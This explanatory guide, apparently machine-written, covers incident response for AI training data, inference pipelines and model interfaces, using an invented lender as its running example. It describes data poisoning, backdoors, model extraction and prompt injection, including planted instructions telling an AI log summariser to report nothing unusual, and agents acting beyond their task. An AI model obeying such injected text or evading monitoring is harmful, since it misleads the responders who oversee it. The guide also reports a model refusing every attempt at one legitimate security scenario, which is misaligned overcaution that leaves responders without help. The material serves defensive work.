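# Preparing and testing incident response teams for attacks on AI training data, inference pipelines and model interfaces

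## What the team defends and what readiness means

An incident response team detects, contains, investigates and recovers from security incidents. Its practices developed over decades of dealing with stolen passwords, infected laptops and breached databases. In an organisation that runs an AI system, the team also has to protect the data used to train the model, the systems that run it, and the chat window or programming interface (API) through which outsiders reach it. Ordinary security procedures cover only part of each, and the gaps are easiest to see by following a real piece of text through a system.

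### One document and one request

Calder Lending is an invented consumer lender, and its figures are illustrative. It uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) every week on 200,000 transcripts of the company's support conversations. It also keeps a store of 50,000 documents, mostly loan terms, policies and help notes, which its software searches for relevant text to give the model. Calder serves 2 million requests a day, about 23 a second on average, through a gateway it runs itself.

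On Monday a customer asks in a support chat whether early repayment carries a fee, and a clerk answers. A cleaning job strips the names and account numbers from the transcript and adds it to the week's training set. At the weekend a training run uses that set to update the model, and the transcript changes the model's parameters very slightly. Engineers evaluate the new model and, if its scores are good enough, promote it to production. The training pipeline is this whole process, from collecting the transcript to promoting the model. The clerk also turns the exchange into a help note and files it in the document store, where a search can find it within minutes.

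Suppose the customer was an attacker who wrote the conversation so that it would end up in both places. This is data poisoning, which means adding or altering data so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as the attacker wants. The two copies need different treatment because the next search won't find the help note once somebody deletes it, but deleting the transcript doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

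On Wednesday a second customer types a question about paying off a loan in March. The chat window is a model interface, as is an API or a tool connection. The gateway checks the customer's session, counts the request and logs it. Search software fetches the documents closest to the question, including the clerk's note. The serving software has loaded the current model from the model registry, a catalogue of released versions, and passes it the question and documents. The registry, serving software and gateway, with their packages, credentials and hardware, make up the inference pipeline. An attacker who gets inside the pipeline can replace the model file or copy every customer's questions without sending the model any input.

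An attacker at the model interface can only supply text, but text can be enough to take control of the model's behavior. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It can arrive in the customer's question or in a document that the search fetched. A note poisoned on Monday may therefore cause harm on Wednesday, in a conversation with a customer who had no part in the attack. A team that assigns each target to a different group, with no common record, will struggle to connect the two events.

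### The response cycle in SP 800-61

The standard American reference for this work is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version, Revision 3 of April 2025, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025). It uses the definition of an incident in US law, which is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy. A poisoned model clearly fits this definition because somebody has damaged the system's integrity.

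Revision 2, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that this cycle suited a time when incidents were rare, narrow and usually over within a day or two. Because recovery now often takes weeks or months, they organized the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is continuous and serves wider purposes than incident response, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Improvement, a category within Identify, links the two groups by feeding lessons back as soon as anyone learns them, even if the incident is still open.

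Revision 3 contains little step-by-step instruction, on the grounds that the details change too often and differ too much between technologies for one static publication. Two documents from 2025 are meant to supply those details for AI. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project under the standards body OASIS, approved its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* on 27 October 2025. The framework covers only what is specific to AI and leaves general incident response to existing guidance, but its list of incident types extends well beyond attacks to include biased decisions and models whose accuracy decays. It includes a matrix of responsibilities and a library of sample playbooks, which are written sequences of steps and decisions for one kind of incident. The GenAI Incident Response Guide, published in July 2025 by the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a volunteer organisation for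 software security, is narrower and covers incidents that involve generative AI.

The table sets NIST's six functions beside some of the AI tasks that CoSAI attaches to them.

| Function | Outcome that NIST asks for | AI tasks in CoSAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set, communicate and monitor risk strategy and policy | Decide who may push new model weights to production |
| Identify | Understand current risks | Keep inventories of data sets, models, prompts and dependencies |
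| Protect | Use safeguards | Encrypt saved models; restrict access to inference APIs |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Ensure monitoring and telemetry |
| Respond | Act on a detected incident | Switch to a safe earlier model, throttle APIs, revoke leaked keys |
| Recover | Restore assets and operations | Retrain from trusted baselines and test before going live |

CoSAI's workflow chapter and many practitioners still follow the older phases. This matters less than it might because Nelson and colleagues map those phases to the new functions and advise organisations to use whichever model suits them. The harder problem is that CoSAI's entry in the Detect row is the vaguest of the six.

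### Where AI systems strain the cycle

The White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to include AI in the standards, practices and tools of incident response teams. NIST began with a workshop on 14 May 2026. MeriTalk, a trade outlet on US government technology, reported more than 400 attendees from government, industry, academia, standards organisations and civil society. NIST's published programme lists speakers and panellists from Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Hugging Face and MITRE, among others.

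The presentation *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divides AI incidents into two categories. "AI under attack" covers adversarial compromise of an AI system, including data poisoning, prompt injection, model theft and supply chain tampering. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm that an AI system causes without such a compromise. An agent that acts outside its task with no attacker behind it is a different kind of incident, which NIST and two other US agencies defined in October 2026 as an "SI control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that actions produced by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor do not count as "uninstructed" under that definition.

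The abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) show speakers differing mostly in tone on whether the existing incident response cycle works for attacks on AI. Robert Saul, who runs AWS's customer incident response team, held that the planning cycle is the same but has new assets, stakeholders and failure modes. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, an AI security company, agreed that the cycle still applies but found one weakness in each phase. James Perry of CrowdStrike stressed that responders' traditional methods were never designed for infrastructure that is so short-lived and so often unlogged. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) goes further and holds that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address AI systems' abnormal behaviour, which cannot be controlled, or their reasons for decisions, which cannot be observed. One danger it names is that a team that cannot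 see how far an incident reaches may shut down far more than it needs to.

These objections concern what people can do within Detect, Respond and Recover, and none calls for a step that the six functions lack. The abstracts are testimony, partly from firms that sell response services, and give no counts of failed investigations. Still, most of the difficulties follow from four properties of the systems themselves.

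A language model can give different answers to identical requests, because it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text and serving software commonly picks one at random according to those probabilities. An investigator who replays a customer's question may therefore see nothing wrong. If a manipulated model gives its harmful answer in 2% of tries (an illustrative rate), the chance that 20 replays all come out clean is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once, the investigator needs 149 replays, each with the same model version, settings and retrieved documents as the original. ExecutiveGov, another trade outlet, lists the difficulty of reproducing incidents among the workshop's findings. Lambros proposes capturing a "reproducibility envelope" before the incident, presumably a record of everything that a faithful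 replay requires.

Harm can also lie dormant in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. CoSAI gives the example of a secret phrase that makes a model classify harmful content as safe. Responders can often find ordinary malware by looking for a known bad file or process, but a backdoor is spread through the same weights that produce the model's good behaviour. The model will pass Calder's weekly evaluation unless the tests happen to include the trigger, so the harm may come long after the attack. If three months pass, Calder will have released about 13 models in between, any of which may carry the backdoor, and restoring last week's version might not help.

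Attacks also resemble normal use. A prompt injection is a well-formed request from a valid account. Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it many times, and each query may look ordinary. According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants warned that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss such activity, and they asked for telemetry on the system's reasoning and execution. Even with more telemetry, an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one in 10,000 of Calder's requests were hostile, it would receive 200 hostile requests a day. A detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would raise about 2,200 alarms a day, and ten out of eleven would be false.

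Finally, vendors hold much of the evidence. Model providers, resellers, cloud companies and API platforms may control the technical records, the model's documentation and the means of repair. Nelson and colleagues already call for contracts that specify who is responsible for what, how information is shared and who has authority to act. They also see an advantage in relying on providers, because a provider can compare events across its customers and may spot an attack first. Calder has its own gateway logs and copy of the weights, so it is better placed than a company that uses a model through another company's API. However, it knows only what the model's publisher disclosed about the original training data.

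### What NIST plans to change

NIST described the workshop in Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, published in November 2026 (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's official term for AI). According to the report, as quoted by MeriTalk, traditional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". Participants also raised problems of containment and speed. An agent with access to several tools and connected services can go on acting after responders isolate one machine, so they may have to revoke its credentials and permissions instead. Automated attacks may also move faster than people can react. Investigators want to keep prompts, outputs and tool records, but these may contain personal information that the company has a duty to protect, a conflict that lenders face constantly.

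The planned revision of SP 800-61 would have a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also intends to revisit its guidance on log management (SP 800-92) and on sharing threat information (SP 800-150), and to set up a community of interest that may run workshops and tabletop exercises. MeriTalk notes that the road map sets no deadlines. The content is also unsettled. In a talk at the workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asked which example incidents motivate new guidance. A team that must be ready next quarter will have to build on Revision 3 and the 2025 documents.

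### From a plan to proof

All of this guidance helps a team write a plan, but a team is ready only when it has shown that it can carry out the response within stated limits of time and error. Nelson and colleagues give high priority to maintaining response plans and to finding improvements through exercises and real operations. They give medium priority to finding improvements through evaluations, such as self-assessments and audits. They do not rank these activities as proof of readiness, but we can do so by asking how much of the real task people had to perform and how little they knew beforehand. For example, Calder might claim that it can have an earlier, clean model back in production within an hour of the first sign of poisoning. The evidence for that claim could take five forms, ordered here from weakest to strongest.

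1. Document review. An assessor reads the rollback procedure and finds that it names an owner and a time limit. This catches a missing procedure cheaply, but the hour is still only an intention.
2. Discussion. In a tabletop exercise the team talks through a scenario revealed in stages. It may emerge that the engineer on call expects to need a director's approval and that the director has never heard of this. Nobody touches the registry.
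3. Drill. The engineer performs the rollback on real tools, against the clock. It takes 95 minutes, because the older model depends on a software package that somebody has since deleted.
4. Live attack test. Authorised testers plant harmless marked text among the transcripts, and the team meets it with its normal tools and procedures. It now has to notice something first. A perfect rollback on the ninth day would be a failure if the first alert came on the second.
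5. Real incident. The adversary is real, customers are on the line, and nobody has agreed the scope in advance.

The order holds only when comparing evidence for the same claim. A team that handled a burst of API abuse well has not shown that it can handle poisoned transcripts. Incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because attackers choose them and the record contains only those that somebody noticed. For some questions, a form lower on the list works better. For example, a good discussion gives the team time to judge whether to tell a regulator, a question that will never come up in a rollback drill.

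Proof of readiness also goes out of date, and for AI systems this happens quickly. Calder replaces its production model every week, so by July, a rollback drill that the team passed in January applies to a model about 26 versions old.

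## The people, skills and authority the team needs

To roll back a poisoned model, Calder needs an engineer who knows the model registry, a manager with the authority to order the rollback, and someone who can judge whether the rollback removed the harm. These people usually work in different departments and may never have handled an incident together. The company has to settle in advance who does what, and who makes decisions when the usual person is unavailable.

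### Roles and observable tasks

CoSAI recommends a team of machine-learning engineers, data scientists, security analysts with AI knowledge, legal and compliance experts, business stakeholders and communications specialists. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gives a similar list in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* and adds the model's owner and human resources.

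It is safer to define each role by tasks that an assessor can watch someone perform without a colleague's help than by profession. A company can fill a list of professions and still be unable to respond to an attack. For example, its data engineer may know the current data-cleaning job but not the one that ran in spring. In the table, the incident commander directs the response, and the service owner is the manager responsible for the product that customers use.

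| Role | Training data | Inference pipeline | Model interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Decide whether to cancel the next training run, and record why | Order a shutdown or rollback within the agreed time | Choose between blocking an account, disabling a tool and closing the chat |
| Security analyst | Find which account changed this file and what else it touched | Check that the running model file matches the approved one | Find every conversation that contains this phrase and group them by account |
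| Machine-learning engineer | Name every model version trained on this file | Restore an earlier model and prove that it is the one now running | Replay a reported conversation with the original model, settings and documents |
| Data engineer | Trace a training example to its source and find every other copy | List the data stores that the serving software can read or change | Remove a document and confirm that searches no longer return it |
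| Service owner | List the products and decisions that relied on an affected model | Keep the service going without the model | Say which tools can go off without stranding customers |
| Legal | Say whether the company may keep and share the suspect transcripts | Invoke the notice and evidence clauses in suppliers' contracts | Say which reporting deadlines may have started |
| Communications | Correct wrong answers that customers may have acted on | Issue an outage notice that legal cleared beforehand | Brief support clerks on what to tell affected customers |

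Some of these tasks are harder than they sound. Each of Calder's weekly runs starts from the previous week's model, so a transcript from one week in March affects every version since. An engineer who names only the March version has failed the task, and identifying every affected version requires lineage records.

One person can hold several roles in a small company, but the commander shouldn't also make the repair, because somebody has to keep track of the time and any other problems.

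The team will also spend much of its time on incidents with no attacker. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that serves US intelligence agencies, presented an analysis in which 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. The sample ends before chatbots became widely used and omits incidents that companies didn't disclose, so the figure may not hold today. Still, the first task at Calder will often be to tell an attack from a bad batch of data, and an analyst can't do that without the machine-learning engineer.

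Job frameworks and certificates give only indirect evidence of these abilities. NIST's NICE Workforce Framework, which employers use to describe cybersecurity jobs, includes AI security among its competency areas. It helps with job adverts and training plans but doesn't assess individuals. Certificate exams mostly test knowledge. For example, ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, uses a multiple-choice exam for its certificate in AI security management. A good score suggests that a candidate understands data poisoning and the usual controls against it, but it doesn't show that she can trace a transcript through Calder's registry at night with the permissions she actually has.

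### Who may take the model offline

CoSAI offers an example responsibility matrix and tells readers to adapt it. The accountable person makes the final decision, the responsible person does the work, consulted people advise on it and informed people are told about it.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI/ML engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
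| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Post-mortem report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

This matrix is a sensible starting point because it gives the shutdown decision to one person other than the engineer whose model is under suspicion. But it names no deputy for the commander and doesn't specify whether the commander must wait for the lawyer's advice. It also leaves out security analysts, data engineers and service owners. In CoSAI's second matrix, for maintaining automated playbooks, product managers are accountable for setting severity, impact and priority, so the business side helps set the thresholds but has no part in the shutdown.

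Suppose that at 3 a.m. Calder's on-call engineer learns that the model is giving some customers a false account number for repayments. The figures are illustrative. The chat receives 18,000 requests an hour at night and one answer in 200 contains the false number, so 90 customers an hour receive it. The engineer suspects a poisoned help note but doesn't know which of the 50,000 documents it is. She could close the chat in two minutes, but the commander's phone is off and the lawyer doesn't get up until seven. If she waits for them until then, 360 customers will have received the false number.

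Naming a deputy is the easiest remedy. If the commander and deputy each answer nine night calls out of ten, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one call in a hundred. In practice the failures are often related, since both may be on the same flight to a conference, or the attack may have disabled the company's phones. The deputy also needs written authority and working credentials, and must know they have them. Even when this works, about 22 more customers would be exposed during 15 minutes of phone calls.

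Pre-approved action limits remove the need for the call. Calder could allow the on-call engineer to disable a tool, return to the last approved model, or close the chat for up to an hour, and require the commander's decision for anything longer or irreversible. One of CoSAI's sample playbooks works roughly this way. When the workflow finds a prompt injection in an agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline before alerting the security operations centre. CoSAI also recommends making forensic copies before containment, so the permitted actions should save a copy of the evidence automatically. Otherwise the engineer may destroy the best record of the attack while stopping it.

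How sure the engineer must be that an attack is real before closing the chat depends on what each choice costs. Suppose closing the chat at night costs $1,500 an hour, and leaving it open during a real attack costs $18,000 an hour, at an average of $200 for each false account number. Closing it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 1,500/18,000, or about 8%. Few engineers would shut down a service on an 8% suspicion unless somebody senior had done this calculation beforehand and put the answer in writing. The service owner has to supply the outage cost, which is a good reason to add that role to the matrix.

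The third remedy, automatic shutdown, is the fastest. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), recommends setting a policy for how to respond to defined scenarios, building infrastructure to enforce it automatically, and having mechanisms to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. According to The Vanguard USA's news summary, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, shutdown policies should also cover outages of the monitoring system and tampering with it. The three agencies wrote this voluntary guidance for super intelligence control incidents, which have no attacker. Automatic shutdown also works against an outside attack, but an attacker may learn to trigger it deliberately and take the service down.

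False alarms are the other problem with automatic shutdown. The hypothetical detector in the previous section raised about 2,200 alarms a day, so a rule that closed the chat at every alarm would close it more than once a minute. Automatic shutdown suits narrow signals that are rarely wrong, such as a mismatch between the running model file and the approved one.

Calder probably needs all three remedies: automatic shutdown for a few unmistakable signals, pre-approved limits for the engineer, and a deputy for everything else. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a mistaken shutdown usually interrupts service for an hour, while a mistaken restart lets the attacker resume the attack. National Law Review notes that under the agencies' practices, training runs, evaluations and deployments resume only when leadership is satisfied with the risk.

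### Dedicated team, specialists on call or generalists

A company can organise these people in three main ways. No source gives tested size thresholds for choosing between them, but the number of people needed to cover shifts narrows the choice. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people at 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for holidays and illness.

A dedicated AI response team with one security analyst and one machine-learning engineer always on shift needs ten to twelve people. Its members know the systems well, practise together and don't have to abandon other work when an alert arrives. Such a team makes sense for a company that develops models for others or runs them for millions of users, where attempted attacks are frequent. In other organisations, the team would sit idle for long periods, and it might lose touch with the engineers who keep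 changing the pipeline.

Keeping specialists on call suits a company like Calder, which has a general security team and, for illustration, eight machine-learning and data engineers. The security team handles the first hour, then calls an engineer who works on the pipeline every day and knows last week's changes. Each engineer is on call one week in eight if one person can cover both subjects, but about one week in four if Calder needs a machine-learning engineer and a data engineer at once. At that frequency, people may start to resign. Engineers also need training in evidence handling because their instinct is to fix the fault and move on.

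A company with 50 employees that uses another company's model through an API may have neither group. Its best option is to cross-train two or three generalists to disable the connection, revoke keys, save logs and call the provider. They can then contain most attacks at the interface, but they can't tell whether a model has a backdoor. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) advises organisations to add machine-learning experts to their forensic staff, either by hiring them or by keeping a specialised firm on retainer. A retainer is much cheaper than hiring, but an outside expert arrives hours later and doesn't know the company's pipeline, so the generalists still have to contain the incident and preserve the evidence first.

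### Dividing the work with the model provider

Under CoSAI's shared responsibility model, providers should secure the model and the infrastructure that runs it, align the model for safety and build in standard guardrails. Customers manage prompts and context, filter inputs and outputs in their own application, monitor compliance and detect incidents. The United States has no settled official division of these responsibilities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities across developers, deployers and users among its areas for future work.

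CoSAI's division of responsibility between provider and customer works best for a company that rents a model through an API. The provider can inspect the weights and serving software, which the customer can't see, while the customer knows what its document store contains and which tools it has connected. The customer is therefore responsible for dealing with an injected help note, and the provider for a replaced model file. The two may need to combine their logs to find out which happened.

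Calder fine-tunes and runs the model, so most of the provider's security work falls to Calder. It still depends on the publisher for answers about the original training data, but an open-weight licence rarely obliges a publisher to answer urgent questions. Calder can keep a verified copy of the weights and follow the publisher's security notices, but it should plan for no further help from the publisher.

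Companies that pay for a model have more leverage, but they have to use it before signing. The Legal 500 warns that a vendor's contract may be silent on forensic cooperation for the AI the customer licensed. Participants in NIST's workshop called for incident notification clauses, audit rights, evidence commitments and clear communication channels, as ExecutiveGov reports. Turned into terms that a responder could use, these become:

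- Notice of incidents. The vendor tells the customer within a fixed number of hours of suspecting an incident, and names the model versions and dates affected. A clause that waits for confirmation may allow weeks of silence.
- Log access. The contract lists which records the customer can have, how long the vendor keeps them and how quickly it hands them over.
- Preservation of evidence. On request, the vendor suspends deletion and keeps the affected model version, even if it had planned to retire it.
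- A named contact. The customer has a phone number for a duty officer who can act, and calls it from time to time to check.
- Cooperation and audit. The vendor answers investigators' questions about the model's integrity and its own suppliers, and lets the customer share the answers with regulators and insurers.

A small customer may be unable to negotiate any of this with a large provider. It can still compare standard terms, log its own requests and answers, and keep a second provider ready.

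### What AI tools can do for responders

CoSAI suggests using AI to gather data for the first assessment, summarise evidence and draft incident reports. These tasks suit AI because a person can check the results faster than she could produce them. If a tool groups 3,000 suspicious conversations by account, an analyst can open 20 and see whether the grouping makes sense. A tool's statement that a system is clean is much harder to check, because the analyst has to search for everything the tool might have missed.

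*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this difference. It tested how AI agents handle a computer after a break-in. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, set up ten cloud hosts, attacked them using real vulnerabilities, and saved a copy of each disk. Between 30% and 40% of the attackers' actions could trigger alerts in a security product. The rest left only silent traces, such as changed files. The researchers then gave each of 23 language models the disk copies and the security product's findings, and asked it to write reports on what had happened and a plan for the repair.

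Experts divided the scenarios into 280 checkpoints. Three language models graded each report, giving up to three points per checkpoint for detection and two for planning the repair. A human expert graded reports on 60 of the checkpoints without seeing the models' scores, and the expert's grades correlated with the models' at 0.96.

All 23 models did better at detection than at planning. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, while GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, at 70.7% and 36.0%. No model completely detected and repaired the damage in any scenario. The plans were more often incomplete than wrong. A typical plan would stop a malicious process and delete its file, but leave out changing the leaked passwords, blocking the attacker's outgoing connection or checking that the normal service still worked. Models rarely recommended testing whether the repair had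 worked.

The agents were also weaker at finding the mechanisms that let an attacker survive a reboot or clean-up. They detected 58.8% of these on average, compared with 75.4% of malicious files, processes and network addresses. They still did far better than one conventional scanner, which found only 2.1% of the mechanisms.

The results apply fairly directly to the machines in an inference pipeline, because these are ordinary hosts. They are much less informative about poisoned data or a backdoored model, because none of the scenarios involved an AI system. Wang and colleagues graded written plans, and nobody carried out the repairs, so the benchmark shows that models leave verification out of their plans but doesn't measure how well they would perform it. Most model families improved from one release to the next, so the exact scores will soon be out of date.

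Written procedures can help models a great deal. When the researchers gave models the general routines of a human response team, without any answers to the scenarios, GPT-5.4's planning score on one scenario rose from 26% to 83%. The same help made GLM-5.1 about 12 points worse at detection on another scenario, possibly because it stopped looking once it had worked through the routines. A team that uses such tools should give them its playbooks and ask them separately what the playbooks don't cover.

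A tool can also refuse to work. Claude Opus 4.7 returned a safety refusal on every attempt at a scenario in which a malicious software package spread and stole credentials. Wang and colleagues averaged its results over the other nine scenarios. If we count the refusal as zero, which is fairer from a responder's point of view, its scores fall to 71.1% and 59.2%, and it drops from first place to seventh. Malicious packages are one of the likelier ways into an inference pipeline, so Calder should test its tool on old attack logs now and keep an alternative from another developer.

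The more serious danger is that text in the evidence could manipulate the tool. Logs from a prompt injection contain the injected text, so an attacker could add an instruction for any language model summarising them to report nothing unusual. CoSAI warns that AI forensic tools can become targets and suggests running them in isolated environments. Isolation protects the rest of the network, but the summary could still be wrong. The tool should therefore have read-only access to copies of the evidence, no production credentials and no power to close an alert. It also shouldn't run on the model under investigation. An analyst still has to read a sample of the raw logs, including some from conversations that the tool classified as harmless.

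## Records and controls that must exist before an attack

Analysts can read only the logs that were kept, and default settings often keep too little. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that runs models for customers, the standard audit log shows that an account called a model, but prompts and answers go into a separate log that is off by default. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* describes an example in which an attacker gets in with leaked credentials while that log is off. The responders can see that the attacker used the model, but they can't recover the prompts or answers.

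### From questions to records

AWS groups an investigator's questions under seven headings: access, infrastructure changes, AI changes, data store changes, prompts and answers, private data, and the application's ability to act. Designing logging around such questions is better than relying on whatever the software produces, because the team can see in advance which questions have no matching record. At Calder, the false account number from the previous section raises six questions.

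- Which model answered? The log needs the version that actually replied, which may differ from the version that the software requested, for example during a half-finished rollback.
- Under which instructions? Engineers can change the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, at any time. Each log entry needs the number of the version in force.
- What had the model read? The log needs the ID and version of every document that the search fetched.
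- What did the model do? The log needs each tool call with its arguments and result, and whether a person approved it.
- What data trained it? A lineage record links each model version to its data and code.
- Who changed any of these? A change log names the account behind every edit to the model registry, system prompt, document store and permissions.

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man asks for most of these, but not the training data. It also asks for a record of where the application used the model's output, which is sensible because text that is harmless in a chat window can do damage if a program runs it as a database query.

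Document IDs would have helped Calder's engineer at 3 a.m. Suppose she has 90 conversations that contain the false number, and each log entry lists five documents. A help note that appears in all 90 but in only 1% of other conversations is the likely source. If the 90 have no document in common, she should start to suspect the model itself.

### What the log fields reveal

CoSAI's incident response framework lists twelve fields as essential for detection and investigation. One of them, token_usage, gives the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

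| Field | What it can reveal | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | The order of events across services | Misleading if the servers' clocks disagree |
| identity | Which person or machine account acted | May name only the application, not the customer |
| prompt_text | Injected instructions and attempts to extract data | May omit the system prompt and retrieved text |
| completion_text | What the customer read, including leaked data | Contains personal data |
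| model_name/version | An unapproved or swapped model | Somebody can replace a file and keep its name |
| token_usage | Scraping, or attempts to exhaust the service | A patient attacker stays within normal limits |
| latency_ms | Overload or unusual workloads | Busy periods have the same effect |
| retrieved_docs | Poisoned notes and unauthorised access to documents | An ID is of little use if somebody has since edited the note |
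| tool_calls | Actions beyond producing text | Useless without arguments and results |
| confidence_score | Possibly, an uncertain or manipulated model | Often unavailable and hard to interpret |
| drift_metrics | Gradual changes in inputs or outputs | Too coarse for small attacks |
| trace_id/session_id | Which events belong to the same request or conversation | Works only if every service passes it on |

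The confidence score is the weakest of the twelve. An image classifier can give one probability for its answer, but a language model gives a probability for each token, and many services don't pass these on to customers. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the OpenTelemetry open standard for how software records its own activity, lists no confidence score among the attributes for a model call.

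A team that has the token probabilities could multiply them, but the result would mostly measure length. If the model gave every token it chose a probability of 95%, a 20-token answer would score 36% and a 200-token answer about 0.004%. Averaging removes that problem, but the average measures how expected the wording was, not whether the answer was true. A model trained on enough poisoned transcripts may assign a high probability to the false account number. CoSAI treats both very low and unusually high scores as possible signs of manipulation, so an analyst can conclude little from the score. If a service supplies no token probabilities, leaving the field empty is better than filling it by asking the model how sure it is.

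Calder should calculate drift daily for each model version instead of recording it in individual log entries, because drift can only be measured across many requests. Even then, an attack that changes one answer in 200 will barely change the averages.

The twelve fields also omit the system prompt's version and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words, although CoSAI asks for both elsewhere in the framework. OpenTelemetry has fields for these settings, and separate fields for the requested model and the one that answered. Its conventions are still in development, so the field names may change. The fields for prompts, answers, retrieved documents and tool arguments stay empty unless someone turns them on.

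NIST lists fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring AI systems after deployment. The usual remedy is a trace ID, which the gateway creates for each request and every service that handles the request copies into its own log. AWS points out that when an AI application calls another service, the source address in that service's log belongs to the application. If an injected prompt makes Calder's chat change a customer's repayment date, the loan system will record only that the chat software made the change, but the trace ID will link the change to the conversation.

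An attacker with enough access may also switch the logging off. AWS lists the events that Bedrock records when somebody changes or deletes the logging settings, and each of these events should immediately alert a person. Calder should send a copy of its logs to a separate account where its AI systems can add entries but not delete them. It should also set an alert for when log entries stop arriving, because at 23 requests a second, a five-minute gap means about 7,000 entries are missing.

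### Lineage, manifests and signatures

The training pipeline has to record a model's lineage, meaning what went into it, while the pipeline runs. The gateway's logs don't contain this information, and nobody can reconstruct the training data from the finished model, which Google (2025) describes as "an uninspectable collection of weights".

The record identifies files by their cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters however large the file is, and changing one word in one transcript gives a completely different result. A manifest lists a model's files with their hashes. For one of Calder's weekly models it might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

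```
model            calder-support, 2026 week 31
created          2 August 2026, 03:12 UTC, by training job 4471
starting model   calder-support, 2026 week 30    5e17...c2

files
  weights.safetensors                            9c41...e7
  tokenizer.json                                 a83e...94
  config.json                                    07b2...c6

training data
  transcripts-week-31.jsonl (200,000 items)      e21a...5d
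  source-index-week-31.csv                       44f9...08

code
  cleaning script, version 212                   d6c0...3a
  training script, version 87                    18be...71
```

The line for the starting model lets the team trace each week's model back to the publisher's original weights and identify every version that descends from a bad batch of data. The source index links each transcript to the conversation it came from. Without the index, the team could find the poisoned transcripts in their cleaned form but not the account that planted them.

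An attacker who can edit both the model and the manifest can replace the hashes to match the altered model. The training service therefore signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends one signed manifest for the whole model, since separate signatures for each file are harder to keep consistent. Before loading a model, the serving software checks that Calder trusts the signer, verifies the signature, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. If any hash differs, it should refuse to load the model.

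CoSAI wants producers to sign a model as early as possible and users to check the signature as late as possible, ideally just before the software loads the model from disk into memory. An insider or intruder could swap the file between those two steps. CoSAI also sees value in a further signed statement at publication, which Calder could use to record the evaluation result and the name of the person who approved the release.

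*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such manifests, which can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and data sets under one signature. Support for custom fields was planned but not yet available when it was written, so Calder might have to keep the lineage details in a separate file and add that file to the signed list. NVIDIA signs its models in this format, and IBM's *Signature verification* gives the commands for checking its Granite models. If the publisher of Calder's base model doesn't sign it, Calder can compute the hashes on the day it downloads the weights. Those hashes would expose any change made after the download, but not one made before it.

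A valid signature shows who signed a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is free of poisoned data. If poisoned transcripts reach the training set, Calder's training service will sign the resulting model like any other. Signing is therefore a strong defence against swapped files, but against data poisoning it only preserves a reliable record of the data used to train the model.

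A manifest covers one model, while a bill of materials lists everything in the system. The team can use the bill of materials to find out in minutes whether it runs a package that has turned out to be malicious. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out what the list should contain for software in general. The G7 (2026) published a version for AI on 12 May 2026. It has seven clusters of information, one of which describes the list itself. The others, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), cover the system as a whole, models, data sets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

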